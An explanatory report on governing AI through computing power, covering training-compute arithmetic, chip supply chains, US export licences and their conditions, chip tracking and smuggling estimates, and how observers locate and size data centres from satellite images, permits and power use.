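# Governing AI through computing power: reporting, audits, security standards and deployment restrictions

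## What computing power is and why governments can regulate through it

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence through the computing power that AI models need. To build one of the most advanced models, a company has to run thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. Those chips, the buildings that house them and the electricity that powers them are physical, so a government can count, inspect or withhold them, which it can hardly do with an idea or a file. Several governments already restrict chip exports, pay for public computing centres, and tie legal duties to the amount of computation used to build a model.

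### The basic terms

Compute means computing power or the hardware that supplies it. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. The size of a computing job is the total FLOP it requires, and the speed of a machine is the number of FLOP it can perform per second. Chip makers write this speed as "FLOPS", which people often confuse with the total.

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. It reads and writes text in tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. During training, a computer runs the model over text, measures how badly it predicts each next token, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. The whole computation, called a training run, begins with pre-training on a huge body of general text. Developers then usually fine-tune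 the model on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that scores well. Training produces a file of weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model without repeating the training. A model is called open-weight if its developer publishes the file.

Running a finished model is called inference, and each use takes little computing power. Under the assumptions in *How much energy does ChatGPT use*, by the research institute Epoch AI, a 500-token answer from a model that uses 100 billion parameters takes about 10^14 FLOP, a trillionth of a very large training run. But people request a great many answers. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development.

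Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images and which can do many multiplications at once. Fast cables connect thousands of them into a cluster that works as one machine, usually in a single data centre. Some developers own their clusters, and others rent them from a compute provider, usually a cloud company. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI, while Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory use their parent companies' hardware.

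### How many operations a training run takes

A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model from two numbers:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The factor of 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a value and adds the result to a running sum, or two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations, or four more per parameter. For a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens, the rule gives 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 10^26.

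Many recent models are "mixture-of-experts" models, which contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. Estimates of their training compute should therefore use only the active parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and was pre-trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Using all 1.6 trillion parameters would give 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about thirty-three times too much, and would wrongly put the model above the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds that lawmakers have used.

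The rule estimates only pre-training compute, and only roughly. Kaplan and colleagues left out the computation that relates each token to the ones before it, which was small in their experiments because their passages ran to 1,024 tokens. DeepSeek's model accepts a million tokens. The formula also omits reinforcement learning, the generation of synthetic training text, and the experiments that precede a final run. These omissions mattered little when the EU drafted its AI Act, because pre-training then made up 90–99% of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, a joint piece by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter. The piece says pre-training compute has since become a steadily worse proxy for capability.

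### From FLOP to chips and megawatts

To estimate how many chips a 10^26 FLOP run needs, you have to assume how fast each chip is, how much of that speed it achieves in practice, and how long the run lasts.

Analysts often use NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, as the common measure. NVIDIA lists its speed at 1,979 trillion FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, but this assumes "sparsity", a mode in which the chip skips zeros. Without sparsity, the speed is half that, according to the University of Tübingen's documentation for its machine-learning cloud. This gives about 989 trillion, which Epoch AI also uses. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. If they achieve 40% of this speed over a run of 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, each chip completes 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 = 3.4 × 10^21 FLOP, and the run needs about 29,000 chips.

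That number depends on the assumptions used. The same run needs about 39,000 chips at 30% utilisation, the value in a worked example from Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Taking NVIDIA's starred figure at face value would give fewer than 15,000. Training with 8-bit numbers, which the H100 processes twice as fast, would also halve the number of chips at equal utilisation. It would not lower the reported total if the developer follows the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers. The Forum's brief *Measuring Training Compute* recommends counting every operation the same, whatever its precision.

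For electricity, each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone need 20 MW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 for the rest of the server and network equipment and by 1.14 for cooling and other losses in the building, which brings the total to 42 MW. Two checks bracket the result:

- The authors of *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) measured an eight-chip H100 server during training and saw a peak of 8.4 kW, against a rated 10.2 kW. With the same building overhead, that gives 35 MW.
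- A different Epoch AI estimate, based on newer NVIDIA systems at peak operation, puts the full overhead at 2.44 times chip power, which gives 50 MW.

So "about 40 MW" is a fair round figure for H100s, but it will soon be out of date. Epoch AI assumes that speed per watt improves by a factor of 1.26 each year, and on that trend the power needed for the same run halves in three years.

The first model that Epoch AI estimated above 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025 (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds*, 2025). The largest known run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. The 29,000 chips needed for a run of 10^26 FLOP are out of reach for a university or an ordinary company, but they are less than 2% of OpenAI's fleet, which Epoch AI puts at the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If that whole fleet could work on one job at the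 same utilisation, it would finish the run in under two days.

### What sets compute apart from data and algorithms

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the usual reference for the argument that compute makes AI governable. The paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI, and various universities and institutes, names four properties. Compute is detectable, because large clusters need big buildings and a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can disconnect a user, and two users cannot occupy the same capacity at once. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and their rated speeds looked up. Its supply chain is also concentrated. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips, largely to NVIDIA's designs, using lithography machines that only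 the Dutch firm ASML builds.

Their ratings for the other ingredients of AI, and for the finished model, are lower almost everywhere:

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

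Data and algorithms are poor targets for regulation, mainly because copying them costs almost nothing. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Skilled people are scarce, but a free society limits how far the government may track or direct them.

The ratings are the authors' judgements rather than measurements. The "high" for quantifiability covers both what a cluster could compute and how much computation went into a particular model. An outsider with access to the site can work out the first, but needs the developer's records for the second. In 100 days, a cluster of 29,000 H100s could complete one training run of 10^26 FLOP, complete ten runs of 10^25, or answer customers' queries. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power "can be easily measured, reported, and verified", but concede in a footnote that measures of training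 compute are not fully standardised.

From the four properties they derive three things a government could do better:

- Visibility is knowing who develops and uses advanced AI. Reports of large training runs or an international register of chips would serve it.
- Allocation is influence over who gets to build what, for instance through subsidised computing time for universities.
- Enforcement is the ability to respond when someone breaks a rule, up to cutting off the offender's access to chips.

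The authors disagree among themselves about which of these mechanisms are desirable, and present them as possibilities.

Sastry and colleagues expect governments to regulate AI where people use it, as most product law does, but they think those rules are inadequate against the most severe risks. They argue that a single copy of a model runs on fairly little hardware, so nobody can find every copy once the weights have leaked or been stolen. Some harms also don't depend on how much a model is used. For example, a pathogen design can spread after one query. A model can even do damage before release, while the developer is using it only internally.

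### The argument in four premises

Put as a chain, the case for compute governance runs as follows.

1. Dangerous capability needs large compute.
2. An authority can see large compute.
3. An authority can withhold it or attach conditions to it.
4. Doing so reduces risk at an acceptable cost.

The link between capability and compute rests on scaling laws. Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, across eight orders of magnitude; by their fitted exponent, ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%. But prediction error does not measure danger, and scaling laws are much less reliable for predicting when a model will master a particular task. The link between capability and compute may also mean either of two things. The first is that whoever wants the most capable model of the day needs more compute than almost anyone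 else has. The second is that a given dangerous ability, such as expert help with a pathogen, always takes a large amount. Better algorithms do not weaken the first claim, but they keep lowering the compute that any given ability takes. The second claim fails if small specialised models turn out to be dangerous enough, if a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and keep most of the skill, or if someone can download the weights. DeepSeek's model already weakens the second claim. By the company's own reading of reasoning benchmarks in *DeepSeek-V4*, the model is three to six months behind the leading ones. Its pre-training compute was about a fiftieth of Grok 4's estimated total, though this comparison leaves out DeepSeek's post-training.

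Observers cannot detect large computing clusters if developers can hide them underground or inside other industrial plants, or split one training run among many small sites. It seems more likely that observers will find a data centre in satellite images but be unable to tell what its chips are doing. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would need about 30 GW at full load. A training run drawing 42 MW would use about one seven-hundredth of that power.

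Whoever holds the chips can cut off a user's access to compute, so a government can do this only through legal authority over the holder. It lacks this power when the chips are abroad, when buyers obtain them through intermediaries, or when a rival supply chain has developed outside its control. A cloud company can refuse to serve an outside developer on a government's order, but at Google the cloud provider and the AI developer belong to the same parent company, so the provider is not independent of the developer.

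Even a rule that works as designed may not be worth having. Sastry and colleagues list threats to privacy, leaks of commercial and strategic secrets, and the concentration of power in whoever controls access to computing power. Controls also give the states they exclude a reason to build their own chips. The premise that the rule is worth having fails if these harms outweigh the protection, if liability or rules on use would give the same protection with fewer drawbacks, or if the authority collects information and never acts on it.

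Rules depend on the four premises to different degrees. A duty to report a training run requires a penalty for not reporting, but not the power to switch off chips. An export ban depends heavily on that power, but doesn't require knowing which model a chip trained.

### Where a rule attaches and what it demands

A compute rule can target a chip, a data centre, a cloud service, a training run or a finished model. The target largely determines whether the duty falls on the chip's seller, the data centre's operator, the cloud provider or the developer. Governments can separately choose whether the rule requires reporting, an audit, protection against theft or a halt. Most combinations are possible. For example, a government can require a cloud provider to report a customer or cut off its access, or require a developer to report a training run, protect the resulting model weights or not start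 the run.

Objections to compute rules often apply to only some of those rules. One objection is that training compute is a poor measure of danger. This is a serious problem for a ban on training runs above a compute threshold, because a wrong classification would prevent a developer from training its model. It matters much less for a reporting requirement.

Where computing takes place matters just as much. Executive Order 14110, which the Biden administration issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports on training runs, large clusters and foreign customers of cloud companies. The run of 10^26 FLOP worked out above is right at the order's reporting threshold for training runs. Its 29,000 chips together perform 2.9 × 10^19 FLOP per second in dense 16-bit arithmetic, less than a third of the threshold for clusters.

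## Advanced chips: supply, counting and conditions of sale

Each of those 29,000 chips passes through a few companies in turn, and a government with authority over one of those companies can influence who receives the chips.

### From design to server

The supply chain starts with a company that designs the chip but usually owns no factory. NVIDIA is the largest designer of AI chips. Its revenue reached $115.8 billion in the quarter ending in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. AMD is its main American rival, and Google designs chips largely for its own data centres.

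A chip factory, or foundry, makes chips by printing patterns in layers on a disc of silicon. A lithography machine projects each pattern with light. Only ASML makes the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which the finest patterns need. Among foundries, Samsung and Intel are the main alternatives to TSMC.

The processor also needs memory fast enough for it. High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips that sits beside the processor and connects to it through thousands of short wires. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. Packaging joins the processor and its memory on one base, and TSMC does most of this work for AI chips too. Companies such as Supermicro, Dell and Foxconn then build the packages into servers, a step with many more competitors than the earlier ones. The servers may also pass through distributors and resellers,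 which makes them harder to track.

US law reaches most of the chip supply chain, even though much of it runs through Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment. All advanced foundries use some, so the rule can cover a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships directly to a third country. The US rules of October 2023 also restrict foundries in any country from sending chips to companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains.

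Controlling chipmaking machines takes more diplomacy, because the Dutch toolmaker ASML and its Japanese counterpart Tokyo Electron answer first to their own governments. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would have American officials negotiate with allies and then impose controls beyond US borders. According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, toolmakers would need US permission even to service restricted machines they have already sold. ASML expects China to supply about 20% of its revenue in 2026, so the Netherlands would bear a good part of the cost of an American rule.

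### What an export licence controls

An export licence is permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. The seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, and describes the item, the buyer and the intended use. Officials refuse by default under a "presumption of denial", while under "case-by-case review" they judge each application on its merits and can attach conditions.

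Whether a chip needs a licence depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. At 8 bits it does twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so its TPP stays the same. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and its TPP is the same.

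Chip designers adapt their products to limits like these. After the US introduced export controls in 2022 and tightened them in 2023, NVIDIA built a weaker chip, the H20, that it could still sell in China. In April 2025 the US government required a licence for the H20 too, and NVIDIA wrote off $4.5 billion in inventory and purchase commitments, The Decoder reports in *Nvidia posts record sales, but China sanctions take a multibillion-dollar toll*.

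In January 2026 policy moved the other way. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in effect since 15 January, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. It covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, provided they were already on sale in the United States. That admits the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. The applicant has to meet conditions of four kinds:

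- **Supply.** The sale must not delay any American customer's order or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. Exports of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of what American customers have received, by total TPP.
- **Users.** The buyer must not be a military or intelligence user, and must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. The applicant has to list intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
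- **Security.** The applicant describes the physical security of the buyer's site. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass on model weights trained on them to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.
- **Testing.** An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States tests a sample from every shipment, on American soil, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

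BIS can check the laboratory results and the shipment counts before the chips leave. The conditions on users and weights concern what happens afterwards inside a Chinese data centre, and the exporter mostly passes on what the buyer has told it about them. BIS reserves the right to confirm the certifications by "any methods it deems appropriate", but the rule does not set up inspections in China.

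The 50% cap is also looser than it sounds, because it compares total shipments to China with total shipments to American customers since the chip first went on sale. A chip that has already sold in large numbers in the United States therefore has a large allowance. If American customers had received a million H200s over the years, NVIDIA could ship half a million to China at once.

The easier review applies only to exports from the United States, so H200s made in Taiwan must first pass through American territory. The US charges a 25% tariff when they enter, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The licence therefore raises revenue as well as limiting supply.

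The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. On 17 November the company announced that it had stopped shipping them and gave no reason. By then Beijing had restricted imports to favour domestic chipmakers. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. China's import policy therefore limited the stored chips more than US export rules did. On the assumptions used earlier for the H100, 600,000 chips could complete about twenty training runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, and 10,000 chips about a third of one.

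The January rule still allows H200 licences, but Congress may take away some of the administration's discretion over chip exports. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, Eastland reports. A House bill that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 42–2 in January would require a licence for chips above one performance threshold, ban those above a higher one, and let Congress block individual licences. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, opposed it as a restraint on the president, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026).

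### Licences beyond China

A Chinese company can own chips without importing them by putting them in a subsidiary's data centre in another country. US licence requirements therefore depend on the owner as well as the destination. In guidance of 31 May, BIS (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips go.

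The Biden administration tried much broader controls in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, anywhere in the world. Chip shipments to 18 allies and partners were exempt. Many other countries could expect approval up to a national cap, and officials would presume denial for the most sensitive destinations. Small buyers were exempt up to 26.9 million TPP a year (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025), or about 1,700 H100s.

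Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Shortly before that date, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The administration formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, as part of a new interim rule. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the new rule's statement that the old one "has never been enforced". The caps therefore provide no evidence on whether a worldwide licence would have worked.

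The November rule again requires licences for chips bound for five countries where officials see a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also covers large-scale renting of chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need the five-country licence if they report monthly (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). An American cloud company building in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. BIS can designate more countries, so the list may grow as trade routes shift (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

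### Registries and location checks

A licence states where a chip is supposed to go. Export controls also assume that someone can confirm the end user after the sale and detect diversion through third countries. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the controls provide no way to do either.

A chip registry would help inspectors detect missing chips. It records the serial number, current owner and location of every advanced chip, and the parties update it at each transfer. Sastry and colleagues list an international registry as a possibility. The entries are only owners' claims, but an inspector can test them without counting every chip. If 5% of the chips registered at a site are missing and the inspector asks to see 60 chosen at random by serial number, the chance of finding at least one missing is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. The inspector has to choose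 the serial numbers and arrive with little warning, since an owner with time to prepare could replace the missing chips.

Location verification means confirming where a chip is by evidence that does not rest on the owner's declaration. One method uses the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that only it holds and sends it back, and the server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, so:

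distance ≤ 300 km/ms × *t* ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 10 milliseconds after sending it a request, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. It can't be in mainland China, since even the island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. The realistic limit is about 1,000 km, because light in optical fibre covers only about 200 km per millisecond.

Network delays make a chip look farther away than it is, but nothing can make it look nearer as long as the key stays inside the chip. A reply after 40 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km, so it might be across the street on a busy network or in Beijing. The method therefore needs servers fairly close to the approved sites. It also does not reveal who is using the chip remotely.

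NVIDIA already has a working system of roughly this kind, called Fleet Intelligence, which data centre operators install on their own servers. NVIDIA says it sends the condition and inventory of each chip to a cloud service. On newer chips, it also checks a signed statement of the chip's identity and firmware. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that NVIDIA has developed software that uses network delays to estimate where chips are operating.

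On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software outside the United States. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, and NVIDIA disclosed no penalties for refusing it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA also gave no timetable and did not say how it would establish location during government audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The signed identity check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on Hopper, the generation of the H100 and H200. Chips that smugglers have already removed will not have the software installed.

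The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal duty. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The House committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), defines the mechanism loosely, allowing software, hardware or physical measures such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill does not require inspections to be unannounced. That is a serious weakness, for the reason given above. The bill also does not compel chipmakers to build in tracking or remote shutdown, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). That flexibility may help explain the committee's 42–0 vote in March 2026.

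The chip industry's association opposed the tracking provisions as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA is a member, but Representative Bill Foster says its staff told him privately that the company could implement them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). His account is based on conversations, not a written statement, though NVIDIA's later decision to require Fleet Intelligence makes it easier to believe. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, together with the AI Overwatch and Match Acts, but Congress had not yet passed the package.

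### How much gets through

Smuggling is the most direct test of whether a government can keep chips from someone. Estimates of its scale differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because they count different things.

The research group C4ADS examined transactions from 2022 to 2025 and identified $13.4 million worth of NVIDIA chips moving along regional trade routes, Tom's Hardware reports. This is a minimum, since it covers only shipments the group could document. C4ADS also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American and Singaporean authorities are investigating. That figure includes purchases whether or not the hardware went to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says his company counted every chip there. A figure between these two comes from the office of Senator Mike Rounds, which cites reports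 of at least eight smuggling networks with transactions of more than $100 million each, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*.

To compare these sums with a training run, assume that a chip costs $40,000, including its share of the server. Then $13.4 million buys about 340 chips, $800 million buys 20,000, and $4.6 billion buys 115,000. It would take 340 chips more than twenty years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. With 115,000 chips, somebody who could bring them together in a few places could build four clusters that would each complete the run in 100 days. The policy would have a minor problem at the low end of this range and would have failed at the high end. Better tracking is valuable partly because it would narrow the range.

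Prosecutions suggest that the true figure is well above the minimum. The US Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to China, and brought a separate case in November 2025 over shipments through Thailand and Malaysia, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. One of the defendants in the March case co-founded Supermicro, one of the server makers named above. These are accusations, and prosecutors may prove smaller totals in court.

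Evidence can also come from the finished models. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that their developers trained them on Blackwell chips. If the finding holds up, the developers used chips they could not legally import, but it does not show whether they smuggled the chips or rented them abroad.

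The American government can keep a chip from a buyer while NVIDIA still holds it, but loses most of that power once a foreign reseller has it. Export controls have made chips scarcer and riskier to obtain in China, but have not cut off the supply. The Senate has passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay informants 10–30% of the fines that result from their reports, but the House has not.

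### Do controls speed up rival production?

Huang has long argued that the controls defeat their own purpose. In May 2025 he said they were "based on the assumption that China cannot make AI chips", which he considered clearly wrong. In his view, a ban gives Chinese chipmakers a protected home market, where they earn the money and experience to compete abroad.

Defenders of the controls reply that demand alone does not produce chips. A Chinese foundry still needs lithography machines, and it cannot buy ASML's most advanced ones. In their view, chip controls raise demand for Chinese chips, so they have to be combined with machine controls, which limit how many chips China can make. The United States has also tried to close foreign markets to Chinese chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "risks violating" American export rules, as Mondaq reports.

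The H200 case is partial evidence against Huang's argument. When the United States relaxed its export controls, China restricted imports, so allowing more American chip sales would not necessarily have taken the market away from Chinese makers. But China may well have decided because of the earlier controls that it needed its own supply, and relaxing the controls later cannot undo that.

Chinese companies' behaviour suggests that domestic chip output still fell short of their needs in late 2026. They kept buying H200s when they could, and Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", The Indian Express reports. This evidence is indirect, because a company may want American chips even when Chinese ones are available if its software already runs on NVIDIA's.

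## Data centres and their electricity

Smuggled chips are hard to trace, but training a frontier model requires gathering tens of thousands of them in one place. Cooling equipment outside the building has to remove the heat they give off.

### Finding a site from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres and the evidence for each. According to its *Methodology*, researchers look for the data centres first in company announcements, press reports and older databases, then in satellite images of the area. For example, after *The New York Times* alerted them to Amazon data centres in Mississippi, they searched Madison County for freshly cleared land and found buildings that matched an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana.

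An AI data centre can look like a warehouse from above, but warehouses rarely have all the same outdoor equipment. Rectangular units with fans on top surround the data centre or cover its roof. Diesel generators for backup power stand in rows beside it, and a nearby substation connects it to the grid.

Permits provide details that the images leave out. American operators normally need an air permit because diesel generators and gas turbines pollute. The application lists the number and capacity of the generators, and often includes the blueprints, the address and the owner. Backup capacity is becoming a less reliable guide to a site's total power, because the largest sites increasingly install much less of it than they would need at full load. Requests to a utility for power can also help. For Colossus 2, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI, Epoch AI (2026) used the local utility's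 account of the power requested and SpaceX's filing for its share offering.

Tracking data centres through satellite images and permits works best when companies do not try to hide them. Some local governments publish permits and others do not, and rules vary even more between countries. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also points out that Epoch AI publishes its method but not the details of how to read the images, so outsiders would struggle to repeat the work.

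### From fans to megawatts to chips

Epoch AI estimates a site's power mainly from its cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Its researchers fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, which predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its size, and the number and width of its fans. Then:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

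IT power is the power that the computing hardware needs. To get the total for a facility, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. The multiplier adds an overhead that corrects for heat from lighting and power supplies.

One building at Google's Omaha site has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimates that the towers provide 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, every three gallons per minute carry away 4.396 kW, so this flow would provide about 212 MW of cooling (144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 kW).

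The number of chips follows from the power:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and network)

A site with 100 MW of IT power holds about 57,000 chips if each chip draws 1,000 watts and the overhead factor is 1.74. The main uncertainty is the type of chip, which satellite images can't show. Unless the owner has disclosed the type, Epoch AI infers it from what that company was buying about three months earlier. Chip counts are therefore less certain than power estimates, and Epoch AI revises them as evidence comes in. In November 2026, for example, its *AI data centers updates* (2026) cut the number of Ascend 910C chips at a Huawei site called Horinger from 118,000 to 104,700.

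Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentifying equipment causes larger errors. Its researchers once mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated its power at 1.5 GW, which was implausible for a building of that size. Their estimates are more accurate when they can compare several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW for the total power of each building, and the researchers settled on 147 MW.

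In its latest ranking, dated 6 November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts a New Carlisle site shared by Amazon and Anthropic first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power. Colossus 2, which led in September, is second with 946 MW, and Abilene has 824 MW. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way, New Carlisle could have 740–1,450 MW and Colossus 2 could have 680–1,320 MW, so their order is uncertain. Microsoft's Wisconsin site may pass both, with a projected 2,263 MW in 2028.

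Epoch AI estimates that its data centre database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The database mostly includes sites planned to reach at least 100 MW, though Epoch AI looks for smaller ones outside the United States. Some sites also lack the usual outward signs of an AI data centre. For example, Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips.

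The 100 MW line matters for compute rules because a run of 10^26 FLOP can be done at a site well below it. The run worked out earlier needs about 37 MW of IT power for 100 days, or 42 MW with cooling. Observers can find the world's largest sites fairly reliably, but they usually look for sites much larger than that run requires.

### What the building does not show

Suppose an inspector knows that Colossus 2's power is exactly 946 MW. At the efficiency of an H100, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about four days. Newer chips are more efficient. Epoch AI projects that the finished site will have the computing power of 1.8 million H100s on 1,531 MW, and at that ratio 946 MW would complete the run in under three days. Alternatively, the operator could use 4% of the site for the run over 100 days and the rest to serve customers. Satellite images would show the same roof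 and fans in each case.

A data centre's roof would also look the same from above after a change of tenant. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 2, but Epoch AI's sources for the site include an announcement that Anthropic would use it from June 2026. Companies often keep such arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) marks Google DeepMind as only the "speculative" user of the Omaha site, even though Google owns it.

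Utility meters provide more information than satellite images because they measure how much power a site draws. The load of a training run tends to stay high for weeks and drop sharply when the run pauses, while the load from answering customers rises and falls with their day. These patterns might distinguish a site that only trains models from one that only serves them, but they are of little use when a site does both or when batteries smooth the load. Meters on separate clusters inside the site could show more, but they would require the operator's cooperation or a legal right of access.

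### Electricity as a lever

A large data centre cannot draw from the public grid until the local utility and the grid operator agree to connect it, so a refusal or a long delay can leave billions of dollars of chips idle. In most of Texas the operator is the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which the state's Public Utility Commission oversees. Since June 2026 ERCOT has studied new requests of 75 MW or more in batches, starting with Batch Zero, to work out how much the grid can carry and where. The transmission plan for that first batch is not due until autumn 2027, according to Texas Energy Report's *PUC Approves ERCOT's Batch Zero Process for Connecting Large Electricity Users* (2026).

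The state can also intervene after a data centre is connected to the grid. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke notes that a Texas law of June 2025, Senate Bill 6, imposes disclosure and curtailment requirements on electricity users of 75 MW or more. Curtailment means reducing a customer's supply when the grid is short of power. It is a blunt way to control AI, because cutting a site's power stops the hospital records and web shops hosted there along with any training run.

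Developers can also avoid the grid by generating their own electricity. A site with no grid connection generally falls outside ERCOT's process, although it may still have to register with the commission. If it burns gas, it needs an air permit, so authority over the site shifts from the grid operator to the environmental regulator.

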